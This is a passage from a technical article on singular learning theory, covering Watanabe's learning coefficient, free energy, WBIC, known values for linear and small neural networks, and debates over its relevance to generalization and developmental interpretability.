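One of its four patches has coordinates $u$, $v$ and $t$, with $a = u$, $b = v$ and $c = uv(vt - 1)$. In these coordinates, $K = u^2v^4(1 + t^2)$ and the density is $|uv^2|$. The exponent is $(1+1)/2 = 1$ for $u$ and $(2+1)/4 = 3/4$ for $v$. No other patch gives a smaller exponent, so $\lambda = 3/4$, half the value of $3/2$ for a regular model with three parameters.

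A function can have many resolutions, but they all give the same $\lambda$ and $m$. Conventions vary between papers. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026), for instance, defines the threshold for a set of functions whose squares sum to $K$, and this threshold is twice $\lambda$.

### The zeta function

Watanabe also obtains $\lambda$ and $m$ from a single function of a complex number $z$,

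$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

For a coordinate with $K = u^{2k}$ and density $u^h$, the integral is

$$\int_0^1 u^{2kz + h}\,du = \frac{1}{2kz + h + 1}.$$

This becomes infinite at $z = -(h+1)/2k$, which is called a pole. The order of a pole is the power of the vanishing factor in the denominator. The largest pole of $\zeta$ is $-\lambda$, and its order is $m$. On the unit square, $w_1^2$ gives $1/(2z+1)$, with a pole at −1/2, and $w_1^4$ gives $1/(4z+1)$, with a pole at −1/4. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ the result is $1/(2z+1)^2$, whose pole at −1/2 has order 2. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ the largest pole is at −1.

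The poles carry the same information as the volume law because $\zeta$ is also an integral over tolerances, $\int \varepsilon^z V'(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$. If $V'(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, integrating from 0 to 1 gives a multiple of $1/(z+\lambda)$. If $V'(\varepsilon)$ has an extra factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the result is a multiple of $1/(z+\lambda)^2$.

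*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) lists rules that often make a full resolution unnecessary. If $K$ is a sum of functions of separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. If $K$ is a product of such functions, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, a single square has coefficient 1/2, so $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has coefficient 1 and $w_1^2w_2^2$ has coefficient 1/2.

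The prior can also affect $\lambda$. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves that the prior has no effect on the coefficient at a parameter setting where the prior is positive. But Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the Fisher determinant, is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes in his review that using this prior makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$, which removes the advantage of a singular model.

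### The free energy

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence:

$$F_n = -\log \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

Let $w_0$ be one of the best settings. Taking its loss out of the integral leaves $nL_n(w_0)$ plus minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{-nK(w)}$ over the prior, if we ignore noise in the data. The exponential is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where $K$ is well above it. The average is therefore roughly $V(1/n)$, the volume at tolerance $1/n$. Putting this into the volume law gives Watanabe's main theorem:

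$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + R_n,$$

where $R_n$ is a random term that does not grow with $n$. For a regular model the penalty is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, as in BIC.

The theorem accounts for the example that BIC got wrong, $f(x) = abx$ with true slope 0. Here $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, so the predicted penalty rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 100 - \log 1.5 \approx 1.90$ between 10,000 and a million examples, close to the exact increase of 1.94.

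Real data are noisy, and controlling the noise is where the proof needs resolution most. In resolved coordinates, with $u^{2k}$ now standing for the whole product of powers, the excess loss on the training data satisfies

$$nK_n = n u^{2k} - \sqrt{n}\,u^k\,\xi_n(u),$$

where $\xi_n$ is a random function whose typical size doesn't grow with $n$. The noise is proportional to the square root of $K$. In the region that dominates the integral, $u^{2k}$ is about $1/n$, so both terms are of order 1. The noise therefore affects $R_n$ but leaves the terms in $\log n$ alone.

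Watanabe proved the theorem in stages. In 2001 he covered the average free energy when the model can represent the truth exactly, a case that statisticians call realizable. In 2009 he described $F_n$ as a random quantity, and in 2010 he extended the result to some unrealizable cases. His 2012 paper states these conditions:

- The parameter set is compact, meaning closed and bounded, and analytic functions define its boundary.
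- The prior is a non-negative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log ratio $f = \log(p_0/p)$, where $p_0$ is the best distribution the model can reach and $p$ is the distribution at $w$, is an analytic function of $w$.
- Near the best settings, the average of $f$ is at least a fixed positive multiple of the average of $f^2$.

The last condition always holds in realizable or regular cases but can fail in others. Suppose two settings tie for the lowest average loss but make different predictions. The log ratio between them averages zero but varies from example to example, so no positive multiple satisfies the condition. When the condition fails, the free energy can follow a different law. Few real datasets come from a distribution that a model can represent exactly, so applying the theorem to real data usually requires assuming the condition.

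### Generalization

Bayesian prediction averages the model's predictions over the posterior. Its generalization error $G_n$ is the divergence from the truth to this averaged prediction. The probability that the model gives the next example is the evidence for $n+1$ examples divided by the evidence for $n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n] - S,$$

where $S$ is the average loss of the true distribution. The term $\lambda\log n$ grows by about $\lambda/n$ with each new example. This suggests the law that Watanabe proved for the realizable case:

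$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

A regular model with 1,000 parameters has $\lambda = 500$ and an expected error of about 0.05 after 10,000 examples. A singular model of the same size with $\lambda = 10$ has an expected error of about 0.001. If the truth is unrealizable but the condition on $f$ holds, the error also includes the fixed gap between the truth and the best setting.

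The $\lambda/n$ law applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, so it doesn't cover gradient descent, which ends at a single parameter setting. For a single best-fitting setting, Murfet and colleagues give the error as $C/n$, where $C$ equals $\lambda$ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one.

### When a more complex solution wins

A network may have several regions of low-loss settings, with different losses and learning coefficients. Watanabe's 2024 review splits the prior into such regions and computes a free energy for each. The total free energy equals the lowest of these to within the logarithm of the number of regions, and the region with the lowest free energy holds almost all the posterior probability.

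Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and $\lambda = 10$, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and $\lambda = 60$. Leaving out the smaller terms, their free energies are

$$F_A = 0.10\,n + 10\log n, \qquad F_B = 0.09\,n + 60\log n.$$

$F_A$ and $F_B$ are equal when $n = 5{,}000\log n$, at about 54,500 examples. With 10,000 examples, $F_A$ is 1,092 and $F_B$ is 1,453, so the posterior probability of A is about $e^{360}$ times that of B, even though B fits better. With 100,000 examples, B is more probable by a factor of about $e^{424}$.

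The odds shift from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B over a span of about 1,000 examples around the crossover. Watanabe calls such an abrupt change a phase transition. Its exact position depends on the terms left out, and a difference of 10 in those terms would move it by about 1,100 examples.

The posterior does not always concentrate on the region that predicts best. If the generalization law holds within each region, the expected losses are $0.10 + 10/n$ for A and $0.09 + 60/n$ for B, so B predicts better above 5,000 examples. The posterior still concentrates on A until $n$ reaches 54,500.

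When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ always has more posterior probability once the sample size $n$ is large enough. If their coefficients are 10 and 11, the posterior odds are roughly $n$ to 1 in favor of the first, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### WBIC

The theorem gives the free energy in terms of $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ depends on the unknown truth. Computing the integral directly is also very expensive. Watanabe's solution was the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, or WBIC, which he published in 2013. It uses a tempered posterior,

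$$p_\beta(w) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)},$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and at $\beta = 0$ it is the prior. WBIC is the average total loss under the tempered posterior at one particular temperature:

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

To see why this works, let $F(\beta)$ be the free energy with $n\beta$ in place of $n$ in the exponent. It is 0 at $\beta = 0$, equals $F_n$ at $\beta = 1$, and has derivative $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]$. So $F_n$ is the average of $\mathbb{E}_\beta[nL_n(w)]$ over all $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the expectation must equal $F_n$ at some $\beta$ in that range.

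The volume law gives the value of $\beta$ at which the tempered posterior's average total loss matches the free energy. When $m = 1$, the density of settings with excess loss $t$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}$, and the tempered posterior multiplies it by $e^{-n\beta t}$. The average of $nt$ is then $\lambda/\beta$, so the average total loss is $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda/\beta$, which matches the free energy when $1/\beta = \log n$. With a million examples, $\beta$ is about 0.072, so the tempered posterior is about as sharp as an ordinary one based on 72,000 examples.

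Watanabe proved that WBIC and the free energy agree in their two main terms. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) gives the size of the remaining error, which stays bounded for regular models but can grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$ for singular ones. With $\lambda = 10$ and a million examples, the penalty $\lambda\log n$ is 138. In the realizable case, Watanabe's bound implies that the main error term has a standard deviation of at most about 8.

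Using two temperatures gives an estimate of $\lambda$ itself, because the unknown $nL_n(w_0)$ cancels:

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\beta_1}[nL_n(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{\beta_2}[nL_n(w)]}{1/\beta_1 - 1/\beta_2}.$$

Imai tested this by fitting a three-parameter mixture of two bell curves to data from a single bell curve, a case where the exact $\lambda$ is 3/4. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimates averaged 0.86 with 50 data points. With 1,000 data points, they averaged 0.78 and had a standard deviation of 0.14. Watanabe had also proposed a shortcut that reweights samples from one temperature to approximate samples from the other. With the same pair of temperatures, its estimates averaged 1.03 even with 1,000 data points. Imai's own method, which uses the variance of the total loss at one temperature, averaged 0.76. Researchers later adapted Watanabe's approach to estimate $\lambda$ near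 a trained network.

### Exact values for linear networks

Few exact values of $\lambda$ are known because each kind of model needs its own resolution. The largest networks with known values are linear, meaning they multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. Aoyagi and Watanabe solved the case of two matrices, known as reduced-rank regression, in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to any number of layers in 2024. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that the extended result assumes the true function is linear and has a rank low enough for the network to represent it.

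Suppose the network has $L$ square matrices of width $d$ and no biases. If the true map is zero and $d$ is a multiple of $L$, Aoyagi's formula reduces to

$$\lambda = \frac{d^2(L+1)}{4L}.$$

If the true map has full rank, it gives $\lambda = d^2/2$ for any $L$. For width 10, the values are:

| Matrices | Parameters | $d/2$ for a regular model | $\lambda$, true map zero | $\lambda$, true map of full rank |
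|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 | 50 |

In the third column, $d$ is again the number of parameters. The full-rank values of $\lambda$ are half the number of entries in the product matrix, so the matrix-insertion symmetry explains all of the reduction below $d/2$. When the true map is zero, counting symmetries doesn't explain the whole reduction. In that case, going from two matrices to ten adds 800 parameters but lowers $\lambda$ from 37.5 to 27.5. With width 1, two matrices and a true map of zero, the general formula gives $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, matching the values for $f(x) = abx$ with slope 0.

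In Aoyagi's 2025 paper, each output bias adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, and biases in the hidden layers add nothing because the output biases can reproduce their effect.

### Bounds for networks with one hidden layer

For nonlinear networks, the results are mostly for a single hidden layer. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes an exact formula for a tanh network with one input, one output, $H$ hidden units and no biases, when the true function is zero:

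$$\lambda = \frac{H + r^2 + r}{4r + 2}, \qquad r = \lfloor\sqrt{H}\rfloor.$$

With 100 hidden units, the network has 200 parameters and $\lambda = 5$, compared with 100 for a regular model of that size.

Watanabe then proves an upper bound on the generalization error of wide networks with several inputs and outputs, again assuming the true function is zero. His example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. If the incoming weights of the hidden units are fixed at random values, the model is regular and its generalization error is about $500{,}000/n$. If the network learns those weights too, the model is singular and the error is at most about $13{,}737/n$, even though it has twice as many parameters. The comparison holds only when there are far more examples than hidden units. With a single output and many inputs, the bound is too loose to show any advantage.

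*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a bound for a much wider range of activation functions. The three layers include the input and output, so these networks have one hidden layer. The bound depends on which powers appear in the activation function's power series, and Kurumadani explains it as a shopping problem. When the true function is zero, the budget is the number of incoming weights, and each power is a shelf of items priced at its exponent. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, may buy part of an item, and can buy at most as many items as there are outgoing weights. The number of items bought is an upper bound on $2\lambda$.

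For a network with one input and one output, the bound on $\lambda$ is half the number of powers in the activation's Taylor series, counted from the lowest, that sum to the number of hidden units. The series for tanh has only odd powers. With 100 hidden units, the count is ten, since $1 + 3 + \dots + 19 = 100$, so $\lambda \le 5$, which equals the exact value. The series for $e^x - 1$ has every power from 1 up. The first 13 sum to 91, and the remaining 9 is a fraction $9/14$ of the next power, so the count is about 13.6 and the bound is 6.8. Only the lowest powers count because higher powers contribute little to the output when incoming weights are small, so a low-loss setting of the weights has to cancel only the first few.

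The bound can be loose when there is more than one input. For two square matrices of width 10 and a true map of zero, the bound is 50 and the exact value is 37.5. Kurumadani also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly, and leaves deeper networks to future work.

### Deep nonlinear and ReLU networks

For deep networks with analytic activations such as tanh, Watanabe's theorems apply under the conditions above, so a learning coefficient exists, but no general formula for it is known. According to Watanabe's 2026 paper, it is unknown how $\lambda$ depends on the size of the network, although an algorithm for computing $\lambda$ exists in principle. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for any polynomial $K$ with rational coefficients, but only in two variables.

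ReLU networks fail the analyticity condition because their activation function has a corner. Kurumadani credits Aoyagi's 2025 paper with finding the learning coefficient for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe prove an upper bound on the average free energy in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023). They assume that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, and that the learning network is at least as deep as the smaller one and wide enough to contain it. If the inputs are bounded, the coefficient of $\log n$ in their bound is half the number of parameters in the smaller network. For example, a smaller network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output has 61 parameters, so the coefficient is 30.5 regardless of how many layers the learning network has.

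This bound limits how much extra layers can raise the free energy, but it doesn't establish that the free energy follows a law of the form $\lambda\log n$. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore have to assume that the generalization error has an expansion in $1/n$ in order to bound it. Researchers estimate learning coefficients for transformers by sampling, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* points out that they have no exact values to check the estimates against.

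## From statistics to interpretability, 2020 to 2023

Few people outside Watanabe's group worked on singular learning theory in 2020. That year, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and four other mathematicians and statisticians at the University of Melbourne wrote *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* as an invitation to deep learning researchers. The paper is about why large networks predict well on new data, rather than what they compute internally.

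### Two experiments on small networks

In a singular model, averaging predictions over the posterior should work better than using a single best-fitting set of weights. Averaging over every weight takes too much computation, so Murfet and colleagues trained small networks with three inputs and three outputs, froze the early layers, and sampled only the last one or two layers from the posterior. The last two layers had 18 weights in total, few enough for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that samples a distribution by a guided random walk. The team then fitted the generalization error to $C/n$, where a smaller $C$ means lower error.

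| Hidden layers in the frozen part | Between the last two layers | $C$, single setting | $C$, last layer sampled | $C$, last two layers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 | nothing | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | ReLU | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling beat the single setting in all four networks. Murfet and colleagues expected sampling two layers to beat sampling one, but it did clearly worse in the first network, perhaps because the sampler has trouble with a singular posterior.

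The Laplace approximation also failed on the last layer alone. With the rest of the network frozen, that layer is a regular model, so Murfet and colleagues expected the approximation to be sound there, but its $C$ was above 1,000 in every network. Singularity can't explain this failure, so it is unclear how much of the failure on two layers it does explain.

The other experiment tested whether $\lambda$ rises as the true function becomes more complicated. The model was a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters, and the true functions needed three, four or five of the units. With 1,000 examples, the estimates of $\lambda$ were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555. They rise as predicted, but each step is about 0.015, smaller than the largest standard deviation of 0.027. A smooth approximation to ReLU, which meets the theory's analyticity condition, gave nearly the same values.

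All the estimates are far below $\lambda = 10.5$, the value for a regular model of this size. When the true function needs all five units, the estimates are also below the correct value. The five creases lie along different lines, so small changes to the weights preserve the function only if they rescale the units. That leaves 21 − 5 = 16 directions in which the loss rises quadratically, so $\lambda$ should be 16/2 = 8. Murfet and colleagues computed the same value for a minimally singular model and concluded that the loss isn't quadratic near the true settings. A simpler explanation is that 1,000 noisy examples were too few to reach the small tolerances at which $\lambda$ is defined, or that the sampler failed.

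The paper lists as open problems how stochastic gradient descent (SGD) relates to the posterior, how to estimate $\lambda$ in large networks, and what happens when no parameter setting reproduces the true distribution. SGD is the usual form of gradient descent and computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

### How the theory reached AI alignment

Murfet is an algebraic geometer by training. He recalls in a podcast interview, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked him what the theory could contribute to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. At first he answered that it wasn't useful. He changed his mind as he read more about alignment, and by mid-2023 he had outlined a way to study how structure forms in networks during training.

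Murfet connects the two subjects because of a worry about training data. Many alignment methods add data that show the behaviour developers want, but he thinks a network may learn this behaviour less deeply than general skills such as reasoning. If the data then change, the network might keep those skills but stop behaving as developers want. He hopes that geometry can eventually help to tell deep structures from shallow ones, but describes this as a motivating story without much support yet.

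Researchers from both fields met at a summit in Berkeley from 19 June to 1 July 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials followed by a week of research talks. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), published on 12 July, set out a research agenda that grew out of the meeting. Hoogland became executive director of Timaeus, a new research organisation that took up the agenda with a grant of $142,000.

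### The argument for watching structure form

Developmental interpretability is an approach to understanding a trained network by following the changes that produced it, much as developmental biology follows an organism's growth from the embryo. It relies on the general claim that geometry reflects structure, along with additional premises about training.

Murfet observes that networks of different sizes, and separate training runs of the same network, often learn similar representations. Because they share the same data, he infers that structure in the data largely determines structure in the network. If so, the order in which a network learns things should reveal something about both.

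The next premise is that learning proceeds in jumps. The free energy formula suggests that Bayesian learning does, but it leaves out lower-order terms. Murfet told Filan that these terms could in principle prevent the jumps, even in toy systems.

The argument also requires sudden changes during gradient descent to be related to Bayesian phase transitions, and this is the hardest step to justify. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior moves as the number of examples grows. In training, "phase transition" usually means a drop in the loss after a plateau, when one network moves from near one solution to near another. Hoogland and colleagues concede that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what one training run resembles. They still conjecture that most of these drops are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, because the same loss geometry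 shapes both processes.

A reply under the announcement of Timaeus gives a partial test for whether a transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. If training moves to a solution with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient, a counterpart should exist for large $n$. Solutions A and B in the earlier example meet this condition. If B's coefficient were 5 instead of 60, it would be lower than A's 10, so the posterior would favor B at every sample size and never switch from A to B. By late 2023 the group had carried out this comparison in a toy model.

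Even if all this holds, the agenda needs jumps that are useful to an interpreter. Hoogland and colleagues list four ways it could fail:

- Only a few important structures form in jumps, and the network acquires the rest gradually.
- Jumps happen almost constantly, with no good way to choose which ones to study.
- Many jumps involve most of the network, so each one is as hard to interpret as the whole.
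- The structures that form are too isolated to combine into an account of the final network.

Murfet suggests that a large model may change suddenly without a visible jump in its loss curve, because while one part of the model pauses before a jump, other parts keep memorising facts and the total loss keeps falling. This makes the premise harder to refute, so testing it requires measuring individual parts of the network. Timaeus said the strongest criticism of its programme was that no one knew how often phase transitions occur. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a comment that sudden changes deserve attention even if they are a small part of learning, because that is when extrapolating from earlier behaviour fails.

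### Clutter or evidence

Redundant parameters support two conclusions about how to interpret a network. The first is that removing the redundancy should make the computation easier to see, because if many settings compute the same function, some of what an interpreter sees in the weights is an accident of which setting training reached. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues took this approach in 2024. The second is that the pattern of redundancy is itself evidence about the network. Murfet told Filan that different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy, and that this makes the theory interesting.

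The clutter reading is clearly right for redundancy that comes from the architecture alone, such as the freedom to insert a matrix inside an attention head. The readings differ on redundancy that depends on the solution.

The two-unit tanh network from earlier shows the difference. Both of these settings compute $\tanh(x)$, with $d = 0$:

- Unit 1 is at $(a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0)$ and unit 2 is dead, at $(0, 2, 1)$.
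- Both units are at $(\tfrac12, 1, 0)$, so each contributes half the output.

The two networks respond differently to ablation, even though removing redundant units would reduce both to the same one-unit network. Setting unit 1's output to zero makes the first network's output zero and leaves $\tfrac12\tanh(x)$ in the second. Both parameter settings lie in the same connected set of solutions, so a low-loss set can contain different mechanisms with the same loss. Later work on a bracket-matching task found different algorithms with equal training loss.

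The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $5/2$ in both settings, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Around the dead unit, five of the seven parameters change the function at first order, and each contributes $1/2$. Around the duplicates, only four combinations of parameters do, contributing $4/2$ in total. The loss grows as the fourth power of the difference between the two units' incoming weights and of the difference between their biases, so each difference adds $1/4$.

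Varying only unit 2's weights does distinguish a dead unit from a duplicate. If unit 2 is dead, only its outgoing weight affects the loss for small changes, and the coefficient is $1/2$. If it is a duplicate, all three of its weights affect the loss, and the coefficient is $3/2$. Murfet described this approach to Filan for a single attention head, whose weights vary while all others are frozen. An interpreter may therefore need to know where the redundancy is, as well as how much there is in total, to use it as evidence about mechanism.

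### Does the theory explain generalization?

Early expositions of the theory linked complex singularities to fewer effective parameters, then to simpler functions, and then to better generalization. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, attacks the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits usually does well on new images, while a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should do badly. An explanation of this difference has to identify what the network has that the polynomial lacks, and redundant parameters aren't enough.

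To show this, Skalse uses a degree-four polynomial with redundant parameters. Its coefficients are products of separate parameters, with 15 parameters in all. The constant term is a product of five parameters, while the coefficient of $x^4$ is a single parameter. The functions $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = x^4$ both fit the one training point $(1, 1)$. Skalse argues that $x^4$ has the lower learning coefficient, although the constant is the more sensible guess.

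That isn't quite right, because both functions have $\lambda = 5/2$. By Watanabe's rules for sums and products, each of the five coefficients contributes $1/2$ to $\lambda$ whether it is zero or not. The preference for $x^4$ comes from the multiplicity, which is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. But his conclusion still holds, because other models have the same problem in $\lambda$ itself. In the model $f(x) = a^3 + bx$, the volume of parameter settings near $f(x) = x$ shrinks with exponent $1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3$, while near $f(x) = 1$ the exponent is 1. The learner favours the sloping line only because of how the model is parametrised.

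Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's claim that singular learning theory abstracts away from the parameter-function map. Foré is right, because the learning coefficient, which determines the Bayesian generalization error, depends on that map. But the $\lambda/n$ law holds for good and bad parametrisations alike, so it can't explain by itself why $\lambda$ is small when a neural network learns from real data.

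In his reply, Murfet separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalize at all, given that classical criteria such as BIC penalize every parameter. He thought the theory came close to solving this, subject to doubts about unlimited data, SGD and Watanabe's technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people use. He agreed that the theory doesn't explain this, and that some writing about the theory had given readers the wrong impression.

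He argued that it does make the second puzzle more precise. If a single setting is drawn at random from the posterior, its expected error on new data is approximately

$$G = L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n},$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the lowest loss available and $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much predictions vary across the posterior. The question becomes why these three quantities are small for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this is a real reduction but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would get closer to an answer.

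His own explanation is that the map sends far more settings to simple functions than to complicated ones, and that training behaves roughly like picking a random setting that fits the data. By "simple" he means roughly that a short computer program can compute the function. He argues that once we assume this bias toward simple functions, we no longer need singular learning theory.

A commenter pointed out a gap in this account too. If a function occupies a fraction $2^{-k}$ of parameter space, about $k$ bits are enough to specify it, given a description of the map from parameters to functions. A function that needs a much longer program therefore can't occupy that much space. This argument applies to any map with a short description, including the polynomial's, so it doesn't explain why neural networks do better.

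Murfet also denied that $\lambda$ is meant to measure program length. When $m = 1$, halving the loss tolerance divides the low-loss volume by $2^\lambda$, so narrowing a setting down to the smaller region takes $\lambda$ more bits. These bits refine a solution within one particular model. Murfet and his student Will Troiani studied programs that run with occasional errors and found that a low $\lambda$ can also reflect robustness to those errors, so a longer program can have the advantage over a shorter one if it is more robust.

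Skalse's criticism matters less for interpretability than for generalization, since a quantity can describe how a network is organised without explaining why it predicts well. But it does mean that a low coefficient doesn't prove a network has learned a simple or sensible function. Murfet said in the same discussion that he valued the theory for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse thought it might help with those.

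### Unlimited data and real networks

Skalse's other main objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, where classical theory already guarantees good generalization. The classical guarantee uses the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points a model can label in every possible way. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable error, a learner needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples. If $d$ is 500,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is about 5 billion examples, ignoring constants. Neither theory therefore establishes how well a model generalizes from 50,000 images.

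*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a stronger version of the point. It accepts that the theorems hold for large enough $n$ but argues that, with finite data, the approximation error can be very large when a model has many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and each raises the loss by only $\tfrac12 \times 10^{-6}\,w^2$. Each adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, so with 100,000 examples $\lambda\log n$ is about 5.8 million. The actual penalty is only about 17,000, because the data barely constrain any of the parameters. The theorem still holds because the difference is part of the remainder $R_n$, which doesn't grow with $n$ but can grow with the number of parameters.

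Even a small model can also approach the limit slowly. For the loss $a^2b^2$ with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, the theory predicts that the low-loss volume concentrates where the two lines of zero loss, $a=0$ and $b=0$, cross. The central square where both parameters are below 0.1 in size makes up 1% of the space. It contains 18% of the low-loss volume at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, 55% at $10^{-8}$ and 76% at $10^{-16}$. Since the relevant tolerance is about $1/n$ for $n$ examples, reaching 76% would take roughly $10^{16}$ examples.

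Skalse adds that the crossing may not dominate if the loss isn't analytic. The function $\min(a^2, b^2)$ is zero on the same two lines, but its low-loss set is a cross with arms of constant width. The central square contains about 10% of the volume however small the tolerance gets, the same as its share of the lines' length.

Murfet answers that researchers have to determine by experiment how far the asymptotic formulas apply. In the discussion of Skalse's post, he reported that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in a toy model, but he later told Filan that the constant term in that model was not negligible.

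Evidence from larger networks is indirect. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), the learning coefficient near one setting of the parameters, for the Pythia language models. The estimates correlated closely with how far the models could be compressed. *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT* reports that, in networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), the LLC matches the known complexity of both memorised and general solutions. These results support the estimate as a measurement at a finite tolerance, but a correlation doesn't show that the limit has been reached.

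### Gradient descent and the posterior

The standard first reply to the objection that SGD doesn't sample a Bayesian posterior is that its noise may make it do so approximately. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so SGD moves downhill with random noise. If that noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, then in the limit of small steps SGD would eventually visit settings $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$ for some $\beta$, which is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. In 2020 Murfet and colleagues cited several papers suggesting that SGD may behave roughly this way.

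The noise in SGD isn't uniform, however, and this can matter a lot. Suppose the network $f(x) = abx$ is trained on data where every output exactly equals its input. Wherever $ab = 1$, the error on each example is zero, so every batch gives a zero gradient. SGD therefore stops at the first point it reaches on the curve $ab = 1$, even though the posterior covers the whole curve.

The starting point determines where SGD stops. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant in this network. Runs starting from $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0.1, 0)$ both learn $f(x) = x$, but the first ends near $(1.62, 0.62)$ and the second ends very close to $(1, 1)$.

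So SGD and Bayesian sampling can produce the same function with different parameter settings. Skalse regards the SGD objection as minor because, in his view, trained networks behave much like random networks that happen to fit the data. That claim is about functions, which may be enough to predict a network's outputs, but an interpreter who wants to know which mechanism produces those outputs also needs the two methods to find solutions in the same regions of parameter space.

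SGD and Bayesian sampling don't always find even the same functions. One commenter on Skalse's post pointed to networks that memorise a modular addition table when a general solution is available, and argued that explaining this requires treating the two methods as very different.

Murfet told Filan that he doesn't expect a general proof soon. The best-understood favourable case is the deep linear network. When its initial weights are small, gradient descent first finds a good low-rank approximation and then raises the rank in steps. Higher rank means a higher learning coefficient, so a Bayesian learner would move through the ranks in the same order. But the theory of how gradient descent does this is incomplete, and the behaviour depends on the initial weights. Filan pointed out that when they are large, the weights hardly change before the network fits the data, and the steps disappear.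 In the free energy formula, the prior affects only the constant term. Murfet speculated that this term might account for the difference, though he said he hadn't thought about it before.

He also distinguishes nearby choices in parameter space from distant ones. When training reaches a point where it can go between two nearby options, the trade-off between loss and learning coefficient gives a testable prediction. If two solutions are far apart, which one training reaches depends on its whole path, and the posterior may be a poor guide.

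In a later review of the developmental interpretability agenda, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that it was missing an account of how the theory relates to SGD and an account of what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general. She suggested replacing ideal Bayesian inference with an algorithm that a computer can run in practice, and looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long the algorithm takes to settle.

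In his last reply, Murfet distinguishes measuring the LLC from predicting which solution training will find. Researchers can estimate the LLC and compare it with other evidence about the network's structure without assuming that SGD samples the posterior, but prediction requires that assumption or a substitute for it.

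## Measuring the region around a trained network, 2023 to 2026

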